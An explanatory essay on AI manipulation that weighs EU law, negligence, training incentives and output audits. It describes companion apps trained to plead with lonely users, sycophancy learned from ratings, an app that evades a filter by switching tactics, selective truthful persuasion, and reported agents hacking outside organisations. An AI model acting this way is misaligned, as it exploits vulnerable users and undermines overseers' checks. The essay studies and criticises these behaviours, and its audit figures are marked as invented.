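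In case 4, the user can complain of harm and of being used, since the company wants her time and has trained the app to get it. The size of the harm depends on whether the app pleads more with the people whom pleading hurts most, which the published experiments do not measure. The company could find out from its own logs by comparing how often the app pleads with users who talk about being lonely and with users who do not.

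## Deciding who is responsible in law

Courts hold people and companies responsible, not models, so if a companion app pleaded most with lonely users, the legal question would be whether the company had broken the law. A judge rarely needs to decide whether the model itself manipulates anyone. But the EU's AI Act of 2024 includes the word "manipulative", so anyone who applies it has to decide whether it covers a system that nobody meant to be manipulative.

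### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the Act prohibits certain AI practices outright and has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaches it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) contains the ban on manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) breaks it into four conditions, and a practice has to meet all of them:

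1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made.
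4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

The ban applies to both the provider of a system and a business that uses it. Releasing the system under an open-source licence does not exempt the provider. A private person who uses a system for purely personal purposes has no such duties.

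Subliminal techniques are too quick or too faint for people to notice, so a plea in plain text is not one of them. Deceptive techniques give people false or misleading information, and "I'll be alone again" could qualify if the reader believed it. Relying on one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, the Commission also counts as manipulative those techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition would exclude techniques that people notice, because it requires hidden influence.

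The distortion has to be substantial. Following consumer law, the Commission judges this by how an average member of the affected group would react, but it lets authorities consider a particular person when a system tailors its messages. A plea that most users laugh at would probably not count under the average-member test, though an authority that considered its effect on one lonely user might decide otherwise.

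Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing one hour of sleep would not be significant, but losing an hour every night for a year might be. Flattery that leaves millions of people slightly too sure of themselves is harder to classify, because the number of people counts but the Commission also expects the effect on each individual to be significant.

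### "Purposefully" and "effect"

The phrase "purposefully manipulative" suggests that somebody must have a purpose, while "the objective, or the effect" suggests that nobody needs one.

The two phrases are compatible if one applies to the technique, which must be deliberate, and the other to the distorted decision, which may be a side effect. Suppose a company deliberately makes its chatbot flatter users to win better ratings, and some users become so confident in their own judgement that they stop taking their medicine. The company never wanted that to happen. On this reading, the ban could apply to that company, but not to one whose chatbot had picked up flattery without anyone choosing it.

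The Commission reads the article more broadly, treating intent to distort behaviour as sufficient but not necessary. It counts techniques as purposefully manipulative if they are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, or if they "objectively aim" to do so. It adds that the objective may belong to the system itself, because the Act's definition of an AI system allows for implicit objectives. This is close to Klenk's view that a function can take the place of an intention.

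The drafting history gives some support to each reading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only in systems intended to change behaviour. After amendments from the European Parliament, the final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it also covered changes in behaviour that are an effect of a system rather than its aim. Legislators evidently wanted to cover some unintended distortion, yet they also chose to include the word "purposefully".

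The Commission's guidelines call for a narrow reading of the prohibitions because the fines are high, so a company could cite them in its defence. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

### Learned or merely incidental

The Commission states that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them, citing Carroll, Chan and colleagues, or because such techniques can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, it exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely.

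The example about training data almost describes a base model, which learns from text full of flattery and guilt trips. But the plea in case 2 is also incidental in an ordinary sense, because it appears only when a user sets up a scene in which a friend might plead. The Commission does not define "incidental", and the word could have several meanings:

- It could mean that the system never learned the behaviour and produced it by chance. The plea would then not be incidental, but neither would almost anything else that a trained model writes, and the exception would be nearly useless.
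- It could mean that the behaviour is rare. One would have to count how often the model pleads in many kinds of conversation. But a model that seldom pleaded, and did so only with desperate users, would be a strange candidate for an exception.
- It could mean that the behaviour is a by-product, which does not help the system do what its developers trained it to do. The plea would then be incidental, because the base model's training score never depended on a reader's reaction.

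The Commission's account of deception supports the last meaning. A system may fall under the ban if it learns to deceive because deceiving improves its performance. A system that "hallucinates", stating falsehoods that its developers did not intend, may escape the ban if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health care. Both systems acquire their behaviour in training, so the difference seems to be that deceiving people helps the first system with its task. By that standard, the base model's plea is incidental, but a companion app's plea that lengthens sessions is not.

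This does not fit easily with the training data example, in which manipulation need not help the system with anything. Perhaps the example is about systems that apply what they learned to people who came for something else. If a company built a fitness adviser on the base model that answered every goodbye with a guilt trip, the company could hardly call the behaviour incidental. In case 2, then, the model has learned a manipulative technique but uses it incidentally, because the user asked for a friend's reply.

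Precautions still matter if serious harm is likely. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in feasible, proportionate safeguards against foreseeable harm and to exclude prohibited uses in their terms. The developer of a base model might warn businesses that the model writes manipulative characters convincingly and needs further training before it talks to the public.

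### Verdicts on the four cases

| Condition | Case 1: person | Case 2: base model | Case 3: chat model | Case 4: companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | No | Yes, if someone offers it with an interface | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Does not apply | Probably not, since the plea is incidental | The flattery, if it helped to win ratings; the plea is doubtful | Yes, if training favoured pleas |
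| Material distortion | Does not apply | Unlikely, since the user asked for the line | Possible, if users rely on the flattery in real decisions | Possible, especially for lonely users |
| Significant harm | Does not apply | Unlikely | Unlikely for most users, possible for a few | Possible over months of use |

The person in case 1 may be the clearest manipulator of the four, but the Act does not apply to him because he uses no AI system. If he were after the listener's money, fraud law might apply, but making someone feel guilty about logging off is not usually illegal.

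In case 2, it matters how the user reached the model. The Act treats a bare model as a component, which becomes part of an AI system once someone adds an interface. A company that adds a text box to a base model and offers it to the public is therefore the provider of an AI system.

The provider in case 3 cannot easily argue that it did not foresee flattery, since OpenAI publicly withdrew an update because of it in 2025. The ban's requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. A user who becomes a little less ready to apologise has probably not suffered significant harm, while someone who loses touch with reality after months of agreement may have.

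The Commission gives an example close to case 4, a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. It also notes that the Act's separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation does not cover loneliness, which anyone may experience, but Article 5(1)(a) might. A company could argue that a user was already depressed for reasons unrelated to the app, and the Commission accepts that providers are not responsible for outside factors they could not foresee. That argument is much weaker if the user has been telling the app about her depression every evening.

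Even then, the connection would be difficult to prove, because each conversation may look harmless. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers cumulative harm but thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm from long manipulative conversations, in which a chatbot reinforces someone's low mood over weeks or years. Krook adds that telling users they are talking to an AI does not solve this, since they can become attached anyway.

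Nobody appears to have enforced the ban against a chatbot yet. National market surveillance authorities are responsible for enforcing it, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office in Brussels and that the Commission lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks of AI. But the inquiry described in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerned OpenAI and Anthropic agents that had hacked outside organisations. The EU has added to the Act a ban on "nudification" apps that began to apply in December 2026, but the Commission does not seem to have revised its guidelines on manipulation.

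### Consumer law and companion chatbots

EU consumer law is easier to breach. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice that falls short of professional care is unfair if it is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. An authority need not prove that the trader intended this, that any particular consumer decided differently, or that anyone suffered significant harm.

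The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless the consumer buys. A salesman who says this out of habit, copying his first boss, breaks the rule just as a calculating one does.

The app's plea is for time rather than money, but a plea that keeps people on a commercial app could still be unfair, because the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive includes continuing to use an online service among the decisions the directive protects. The directive applies only to traders, so again it doesn't cover the person in case 1.

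In November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording omits "purposefully", and under its second part a court would often not have to decide whether a plea was manipulation, though it might still have to decide whether a chatbot's replies are part of the trader's interface. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements. The Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions.

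Another proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 2026, would require providers of chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Roeingh describes a grey area between regular use and reliance, which includes a bot that acts upset when a child leaves. The proposal does not expressly address how developers train a model, so the same rule would cover a bot that learned to plead from novels and one that was rewarded in training because its pleas worked.

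American states have begun to pass their own laws. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. An operator could do both and still train its app to maximize session length. As Jordan Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, people injured by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

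Product liability suits can challenge more of a product's design. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Companion platforms have since settled five wrongful-death cases, according to Jordan Mills. These settlements don't show how a jury would have judged the design.

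The judge's distinction would probably separate case 4 from case 2, because training on session length is a design decision, while a line that a base model writes for a user's story looks more like expression. In many American states, a claimant can prove that a design was defective by showing that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The claimant does not have to prove intent or establish that the plea counts as manipulation.

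### Blaming the designer's lack of care

Negligence also depends on foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives, and the same ideas could explain unintended manipulation. On this proposal, a model's message is manipulative if the model's developers should have foreseen that it would influence people improperly and did not take reasonable steps to prevent this. The proposal requires no view about the model's mind, and it identifies someone the user can complain to.

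The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable steps in 1947. Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking it, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of that harm. Suppose an app has 2,000 users who are so lonely that a plea does each of them €100 worth of harm. If the app pleads with one user in ten at random, it reaches about 200 of them and the expected harm is €20,000. A filter that removes pleas and costs €5,000 is then worth buying, and a company that does without it is careless. If the app has learned to plead with every lonely user, the expected harm is €200,000, and even a filter that cost €150,000 would be worth buying. Real courts seldom have such figures, and much of the argument would be about what the company could have known. But nothing in the calculation depends on what the model or the company wanted.

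The objection to the proposal is that a careless developer does not make the model a manipulator. Suppose a pet shop takes in a parrot that learned to say "Don't leave me, I'm so lonely" from a previous owner. The shopkeeper keeps it by the door, and an old man with little money comes in every day and buys something to please the bird. If she ought to have noticed, she has been careless about him. Her carelessness does not make the parrot a manipulator, and moving the cage to a back room would not change the parrot. Now suppose she sees that the parrot is good for sales and puts it beside the till for that reason. She is then manipulating her customers because she is using the parrot to get them to buy more, not because she is careless.

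The Commission's exception for incidental behaviour is open to a similar objection. Suppose two companies release identical models that make the same incidental pleas and are equally likely to cause serious harm. One company has tested its model and warned users, and the other has done nothing. Under the guidelines, the careful company's system does not deploy "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but the careless company's system may. The models write the same sentences for the same reasons, so it is odd to call this a difference in technique. The oddity does little damage in law, where the practical question is which company should be fined, but it makes the guidelines a poor basis for deciding what manipulation is.

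Negligence also has to concern a particular harm. If that harm is manipulation, the proposal needs a definition of manipulation that does not depend on how careful the developers were, which still requires choosing among the rival definitions. If the harm is lost sleep or dependence, the developers committed the ordinary fault of selling a product without making it safe enough. The proposal therefore explains responsibility fairly well but does not define manipulation.

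Developers can be negligent in any of the three cases that involve a model. In case 2, a company might offer a base model as a friend for lonely people without testing it. In case 3, it might measure only ratings and never check whether flattery was rising. In case 4, the company may be more than negligent if it has learned from its logs that pleas keep lonely users online and it keeps training for session length.

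## Choosing between rules about incentives and rules about outputs

A company whose logs show that its app pleads most with lonely users can forbid the pleas, or it can stop rewarding them. Its engineers might write the two rules like this:

- Incentive rule: we do not train the model on any measure that rises when a user feels guilty about leaving.
- Output rule: the model does not make users feel guilty about ending a conversation, and does not praise anything regardless of its merit.

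Staff can check the incentive rule by reading the training code and the records of what data went into training, and the output rule by reading replies. Outsiders can usually check only the output rule, because companies seldom publish how they train their apps.

The incentive rule, like Pepp and colleagues' definition, concerns why a behaviour occurs, while the output rule, like Wood's and Barnhill's definitions, concerns the influence itself. But a developer need not adopt the rule that matches the definition she prefers. A rule must be easy to check and hard to evade, and can ignore unusual cases that a definition must classify correctly, such as streaks of mud and sincere sulkers.

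### Removing an incentive and hiding it

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* distinguishes two ways of dealing with a system's incentive to influence people. Developers can remove the incentive by limiting what the system can do to people or by changing its reward, for instance by heavily penalizing influence. They can also hide the incentive without changing the environment, by making the training calculation ignore the effect of the system's outputs on some part of the user's state.

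A company that runs a companion app could remove the incentive in several ways. It could stop training on session length. It could have the app send a fixed, friendly goodbye whenever a user says she is leaving, instead of letting the model choose one. Or it could stop counting session time when she says goodbye, so that nothing the model writes afterwards can earn a reward. The last change is the easiest, but it only covers the farewell, and the model could still earn more by making her reluctant to say goodbye.

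Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a way to remove a system's incentive to influence a "delicate state", a part of the world that is both hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Designers may have no defensible ranking of such beliefs, or nobody may trust them to write one, so the usual remedy of finding a better reward does not help. It is safer to give the system no reason to change the beliefs.

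Their method scores an action only by those of its effects that do not pass through the delicate state. In the causal influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use to find incentives, this amounts to cutting the path that runs from the decision through the user's state to the reward. Let a be a reply, ā a default reply such as a plain goodbye, and Z the user's guilt. Ordinary training on session length U scores the reply by

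E[U(a, Z_a)],

where Z_a is the guilt that this reply causes. The path-specific objective scores it by

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where Z_ā is the guilt she would have felt after the default reply. With some made-up figures for a companion app:

| Reply to a goodbye | Extra minutes in reality | Extra minutes if her guilt stayed as it would be after a plain goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 1 | 1 |
| Joke | 4 | 4 |
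| Plea | 6 | 2 |

Ordinary training favours the plea. Path-specific training favours the joke, because it no longer credits the plea with the minutes that guilt produced. It still credits the plea with two minutes, because some users would stay out of curiosity or to argue. Farquhar and colleagues describe their method as removing the incentive, but in the other paper's terms it hides the incentive, since in reality the plea still keeps people longest.

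Z_ā has to be estimated, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to do it: simulate what would happen under a policy the designers trust, write a rule for how the state tends to change by itself, or assume the state stays as it was. The last is probably good enough for a single farewell. For dependence that grows over months, though, the company would have to predict how lonely the user would have become without the app.

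A toy example in the paper shows a limit of the method. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. Pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10, so an ordinary agent pushes. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as though the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path and earns 10 points.

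The agent has an incentive to profit from the accident but not to cause it. An app might behave the same way if its developers removed only the reward for making a user lonelier. A reply that worked because she was already lonely would still score well. The developers would also have to remove the reward for making her feel guilty, or for stirring any other feeling that a lonely person is easily made to act on.

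Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommendation systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the system chose articles at random.

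They conclude from this that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are subject to many influences. Guilt about leaving a friend looks less stable. A model that copies pleas from novels may make its readers feel guilty even though it has no incentive to.

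The remaining difficulties are practical. Developers need a causal diagram of the user, although it is unclear how to divide a person into variables. They need to observe feelings that people may not report. When effects run over several steps, no experiment can measure the path-specific part, so developers must rely on simulated users or further assumptions. They must also decide which states are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. In the experiment with the companion Jessie, people stayed longest when it hinted that it had one more thing to say, and this tactic worked through curiosity. Treating only guilt as delicate would not rule out that tactic, while adding curiosity would penalise an app for being interesting.

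### The tutoring objection

Teaching is a counterexample to a broad incentive rule. Suppose a tutoring program earns a reward when a pupil passes a test on fractions. It can raise her score only by changing what she believes about them. If her beliefs count as a delicate state, the training calculation assumes that she believes the same thing after every lesson, so a clear explanation scores no better than silence. The tutor is useful only because its training rewards it for changing beliefs. The same is true of a program that helps smokers quit and a news service that corrects its readers' mistakes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* makes a related point about measuring harm, which is that if every change in a person counted as damage, a news recommender would be considered harmful for keeping its users informed.

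One reply is to protect fewer of the pupil's mental states from influence. The developers could protect her fear of disappointing the tutor but not her grasp of fractions. A tutor that made her feel guilty for skipping a lesson would then get no credit for the extra practice her guilt produced.

Another reply is that incentives differ in whether they check the pupil's new belief. Her test answers are marked right or wrong whatever she thinks of the tutor, so a tutor rewarded for her test score gains nothing by convincing her that a half plus a third is two fifths. Session length provides no such check, since an hour spent out of guilt counts the same as an hour well spent. Ratings are in between. A user can check a proof before rating it, but when a chat model tells her that she was right in a quarrel, her rating may only reflect how pleasant that was to hear.

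The developers could therefore narrow the incentive rule so that training may reward a change in users' beliefs only if something other than the users' approval or continued use determines whether the belief is correct. This would allow the tutor, as well as a program that teaches people to spot fraud. The rule becomes restrictive on questions with no independent way to check the answer, such as those about politics, religion or whether to leave a partner. On these questions, a developer would have to give up rewards for moving people in any direction, which is roughly what Farquhar and colleagues recommend for a state that nobody can rank as better or worse.

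Under the narrow rule, a tutor rewarded for test scores might still frighten pupils into working or teach tricks that help only on the test. But the objection succeeds only against a rule that protects everything in the user's mind, and few developers would want that rule.

### Company rules on manipulation and flattery

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the Model Spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. The revision of 29 October 2026 organises it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two that bear on manipulation. Under honesty and transparency, a model should not misstate its knowledge, actions or doubts. Under human agency, it should leave people better able to understand things and make their own decisions. The first value concerns the model's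 method, and the second concerns its effect on people.

An older passage of the Spec, quoted here from a copy on the Chinese developer site CSDN, promises that OpenAI will not let its models be "used for targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds these red lines unchanged. The words "used for" imply that somebody has an aim. The promise clearly covers a swindler who uses a chat model to write to lonely people. It much less clearly covers a chat model that has picked up flattery from its raters, because nobody is using the model for that.

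The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version come closer to flattery. One criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". That concerns the model's aims, and would fit case 3 if the model had learned from ratings to please people. The same passage also warns against the opposite fault, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and substitutes its own judgement for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email that she may regret, the model can raise considerations that help her reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This guidance is about method, and of everything Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, it is the closest to a requirement to influence people by giving them reasons.

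Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz says the Spec lays down principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision widened the difference. A description of character focuses on what the model is trying to do. That suits a chat model, which plays much the same character in every conversation, but it applies poorly to a base model, which will write an honest friend or a clinging one depending on the prompt.

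Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI's revision dropped instructions to be kind and to love humanity, which the company had classed as style. His complaint applies to pleas as well as tone, because a model that cared about the user would have its own reason not to keep her up late, with or without a rule against it.

These rules also need exceptions for people who want what they forbid. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override, and Mowshowitz reports that the order of authority is essentially the same in the new version. If the rule against emotional pressure were a default, the user in case 2 could switch it off to get a believable friend for her story. But if a company offering AI companions could switch it off for all its users, the default would not protect them.

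OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a framework for model behaviour. Accordingly, the Spec's passages on manipulation and approval describe how a model should act, not what OpenAI may reward in training. Outsiders can compare a model's replies with these passages, though OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

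### Testing outputs

After the 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that problems with a model's personality should be "launch blocking", according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). This rule about outputs applies at release, so it needs a test that a model can fail.

OpenAI has published scores on its alignment blog for how well its models comply with the Spec. The later models of the GPT-5 generation mostly score in the mid-to-high 80s. Among earlier models, those that reason before answering complied distinctly more than those that do not, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI expected some improvement because it had changed the Spec since training the older models, but it thinks much of the gain is real. The score covers everything from dangerous requests to the general quality of the work, so a model could do well overall and still flatter most of the people who show it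 their poems.

Results for one behaviour in one kind of conversation are more useful. Anthropic looked for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found it in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two subjects it described as exceptions (Willison quotes the figures). Nobody can mark answers on these subjects as right or wrong, so a company would find it hard to write a reward that corrected the model.

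Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that labels manipulative wording during a conversation. In their study, 488 people sought advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective, and some of them used the interface, called DISARM. Its prototype drew on a list of 17 tactics, such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, sorted into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. DISARM marks the relevant words in a reply, explains how they might influence the reader and names the hidden incentive they could serve. People who saw these disclosures moved 78% less towards the model's objective than people who did not.

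That is a large effect, especially since a plain "written by AI" label changed almost nothing in other studies. Telling readers how a sentence could influence them may help more than telling them that an AI wrote it. But Smith and colleagues had given the model its hidden objective, so the incentive that the interface disclosed was always real. A tool that monitored a commercial app would have to guess the incentive. In preliminary interviews with 12 people, the disclosures also added little when the manipulation was already obvious, and people rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic found so far.

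A further problem is that counts of manipulative phrases may not measure influence, as the studies by Akbulut and colleagues suggest.

### Where each rule fails

The base model in case 2 satisfies the incentive rule. Nothing in its training rewards making a reader feel guilty, so an inspector who read only the training code would approve it. If a company then offered the model to the public as an adviser, users would see flattery and pleading as often as they occur in the training text.

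Companies can also break the spirit of the incentive rule without defining a reward, by training the next model only on conversations that continued. The rule should therefore cover the choice of training text. It would then apply to filtered logs but still not to novels.

The output rule has the opposite gap. A shopping assistant whose training rewards sales might describe a kettle with 100 genuine reviews, 70 of them favourable, by quoting five favourable reviews word for word. Everything it writes is true, relevant and polite, and a reader checking the reply for flattery, guilt or false urgency would find none. The assistant influences the reader by leaving out the other reviews. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot misled users in the same way when it could report only truths.

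Even someone who knows about the other reviews can't tell from a single reply whether the assistant favours positive ones. An assistant that picked five of the 100 reviews at random would get five favourable ones about 16% of the time, while the assistant rewarded for sales might do so every time. An output rule can catch this kind of selection if it applies to rates over many conversations. Most filters can't, because they check one reply at a time.

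Output rules are also too broad. The plea in case 2 breaks the rule against making users feel guilty, although the user asked for a friend's reply and got a believable one. An exception for fiction would allow the plea, but a companion company could then argue that its whole product is fiction.

Klenk doubts that reading the text can ever be enough to identify manipulation. He also says that people have a questionable record of noticing it, and that their judgements sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions. A company that hopes to train manipulation out of a model using people's labels would therefore get more reliable labels by asking a simpler question, such as whether a reply suggests that something bad will happen if the user leaves.

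### A rule about giving people real reasons

A third rule would require the model to influence people only by giving them real reasons. It applies to the kettle, because the reader has a reason to know about the 30 unfavourable reviews, and to a base model's plea, because nobody will be alone if the user logs off. Unlike the broad incentive rule, it permits teaching.

The rule has a strict and a lenient form. Under the strict form, which is Klenk's view, an app trained on session length fails even when it keeps people with a true and useful answer. Under the lenient form, a reply passes if it gives the user good reasons, so that answer would pass. The lenient form is the better starting point for a developer, who can use it to approve a reply without an account of the model's purposes. But it has to cover what the model leaves out as well as what it writes. Otherwise a reply that quoted five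 genuine reviews would pass, whatever it left out.

One could turn Klenk's comparison, between the actual reply and one written to reveal reasons, into a test by changing the prompt in two different ways:

1. Take a conversation in which the user says goodbye, and write a version in which she has a good reason to stay, such as a form that will not save by itself.
2. Write other versions in which nothing gives her a reason to stay but she is easier to move, for instance because she has said that she feels guilty about letting people down.
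3. Let the model reply to every version several hundred times, and count how often it tries to keep her.

A model that satisfies the rule will try to keep her from leaving more often when the form is unsaved, but no more often when she is prone to guilt. A model that uses whatever works will try more often when she is prone to guilt. A model that pleads at the same rate in every version also fails, because it pleads out of habit and ignores reasons. Unlike the earlier test for intent, this test does not depend on whose aim the reply serves, so it applies whether the pleading is the model's own or a character's.

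Some adaptation to people is harmless. A good tutor explains fractions differently to an anxious pupil, and the test must not penalize that. The testers therefore have to choose weaknesses that are irrelevant to the subject being discussed, and they will sometimes disagree about which weaknesses qualify.

The rule also seems too demanding for ordinary conversation. Jokes, a warm tone and kind words to someone whose dog has died don't give people reasons. Cohen's point that much non-rational influence helps people get along applies to programs too. A workable version would allow warmth and cover only attempts to change what someone believes or does. Even then, comfort can keep a lonely person talking, and somebody must judge when it has become a way of doing that.

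### An invented audit of 1,000 prompts

In a hypothetical audit with invented numbers, auditors give each model 1,000 prompts. In 400, the user says goodbye. In another 400, the user shows the model a story or business plan that independent readers have judged weak. In the remaining 200, the user asks whether to spend less time chatting with the model, and the prompt includes ten true facts, five for cutting back and five against.

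Each prompt gets one reply. Raters who do not know which model wrote a reply mark whether a reply to a goodbye presents leaving as having a downside, and whether a reply about a weak piece praises it more than the independent readers did. For the last group of prompts, they record which facts the reply repeats. The auditors also run earlier versions of the models in cases 3 and 4, from before the relevant stage of training, as in the earlier comparison of stages.

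| Model (invented results) | Pleas in 400 goodbyes | Undeserved praise for 400 weak pieces | Share of repeated facts that favour staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: base model | 48 | 100 | 50% |
| Case 3: chat model before training on ratings | 20 | 88 | 51% |
| Case 3: chat model after training on ratings | 22 | 212 | 53% |
| Case 4: companion app before training on session length | 24 | 90 | 52% |
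| Case 4: companion app after training on session length | 140 | 104 | 81% |

The base model pleads at 12% of goodbyes and overpraises a quarter of the weak pieces, and no reward explains either behavior. If its users are writing stories, nothing needs fixing. If a company wants to offer it as an adviser, the remedy is to change the data by training it further on conversations in which an assistant says goodbye plainly and gives honest opinions. The company should check who wrote those conversations, since a chat model trained on ratings may have put its own flattery into them. Deleting every flatterer from the original training text would be worse, because it would remove a large part of literature, and a model that had never read a guilt trip would be little help to a user facing one.

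In case 3, undeserved praise rises from 22% to 53% during training on ratings, an increase far too large to be chance, so the reward needs to change. The company could ask its raters to judge the story before they see the model's assessment, or give the reward model the independent readers' verdicts to compare with the praise. A filter would work poorly because it would have to block more than half of the replies to weak pieces, leaving those users without an answer.

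The chat model's pleas barely change, from 20 to 22, so the ratings did not produce them, and a filter makes sense here. Suppose the filter catches 90% of pleas and wrongly blocks 4% of other replies. Out of 400 goodbyes, it would block about 20 pleas and 15 harmless replies. More than four in ten of the blocked replies would be harmless, but users would lose nothing by it because a plain goodbye can replace any of them.

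The remedies have different effects in Case 4, where pleas rise from 6% of goodbyes to 35%. Among the 100 goodbyes that the auditors wrote for users who had mentioned being lonely, pleas rise from 6 to 80. Among the other 300, they rise from 18 to 60. The same filter would catch about 126 of the 140 pleas, and the company might announce that it had solved the problem.

Suppose the company keeps the filter running and trains the model on session length again. A new audit finds only 10 pleas, but hints that the app has something exciting to reveal have risen from 12 to 96 in 400 goodbyes. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained changed tactics similarly. While the reward remains, training tends to favour whatever tactics each new filter does not recognise.

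The last column shows that after training on session length, 81% of the facts that the app repeats favour staying. The app states nothing false and need not plead, and no filter that checks single replies would find the problem. A path-specific objective that protected only the user's guilt from influence would reduce the pleas but not this selection of facts, which works through her beliefs. The company has to stop rewarding session length, at least in conversations about how much time to spend with the app.

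Stopping the reward does not undo what the model has already learned, because its parameters stay the same. The company would do better to go back to the version from before that stage, which produces pleas at 24 of the 400 goodbyes, and then filter out those pleas or train them away with better examples.

| What the audit finds | Remedy | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Common before any training on users' reactions | Change the data | Whether another model's flattery came in with the new conversations |
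| Rises when a reward is added | Change the reward and return to the earlier version | Whether the behaviour returns under another name |
| Rare, easy to recognise and unaffected by the reward | Filter the output | How many harmless replies the filter blocks |
| Visible only in rates over many replies | Change the reward, since a filter sees one reply at a time | The same rates, in fresh conversations |

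A single audit before release is not enough. Klenk notes that Microsoft's chatbot Tay worked well at first but began to behave badly as it adapted to what users wrote, and he cites a proposal to keep monitoring systems after they go into use. For a companion app, it makes sense to repeat the audit whenever the company trains on new logs, because those logs include users' replies to every plea that got past the filter.
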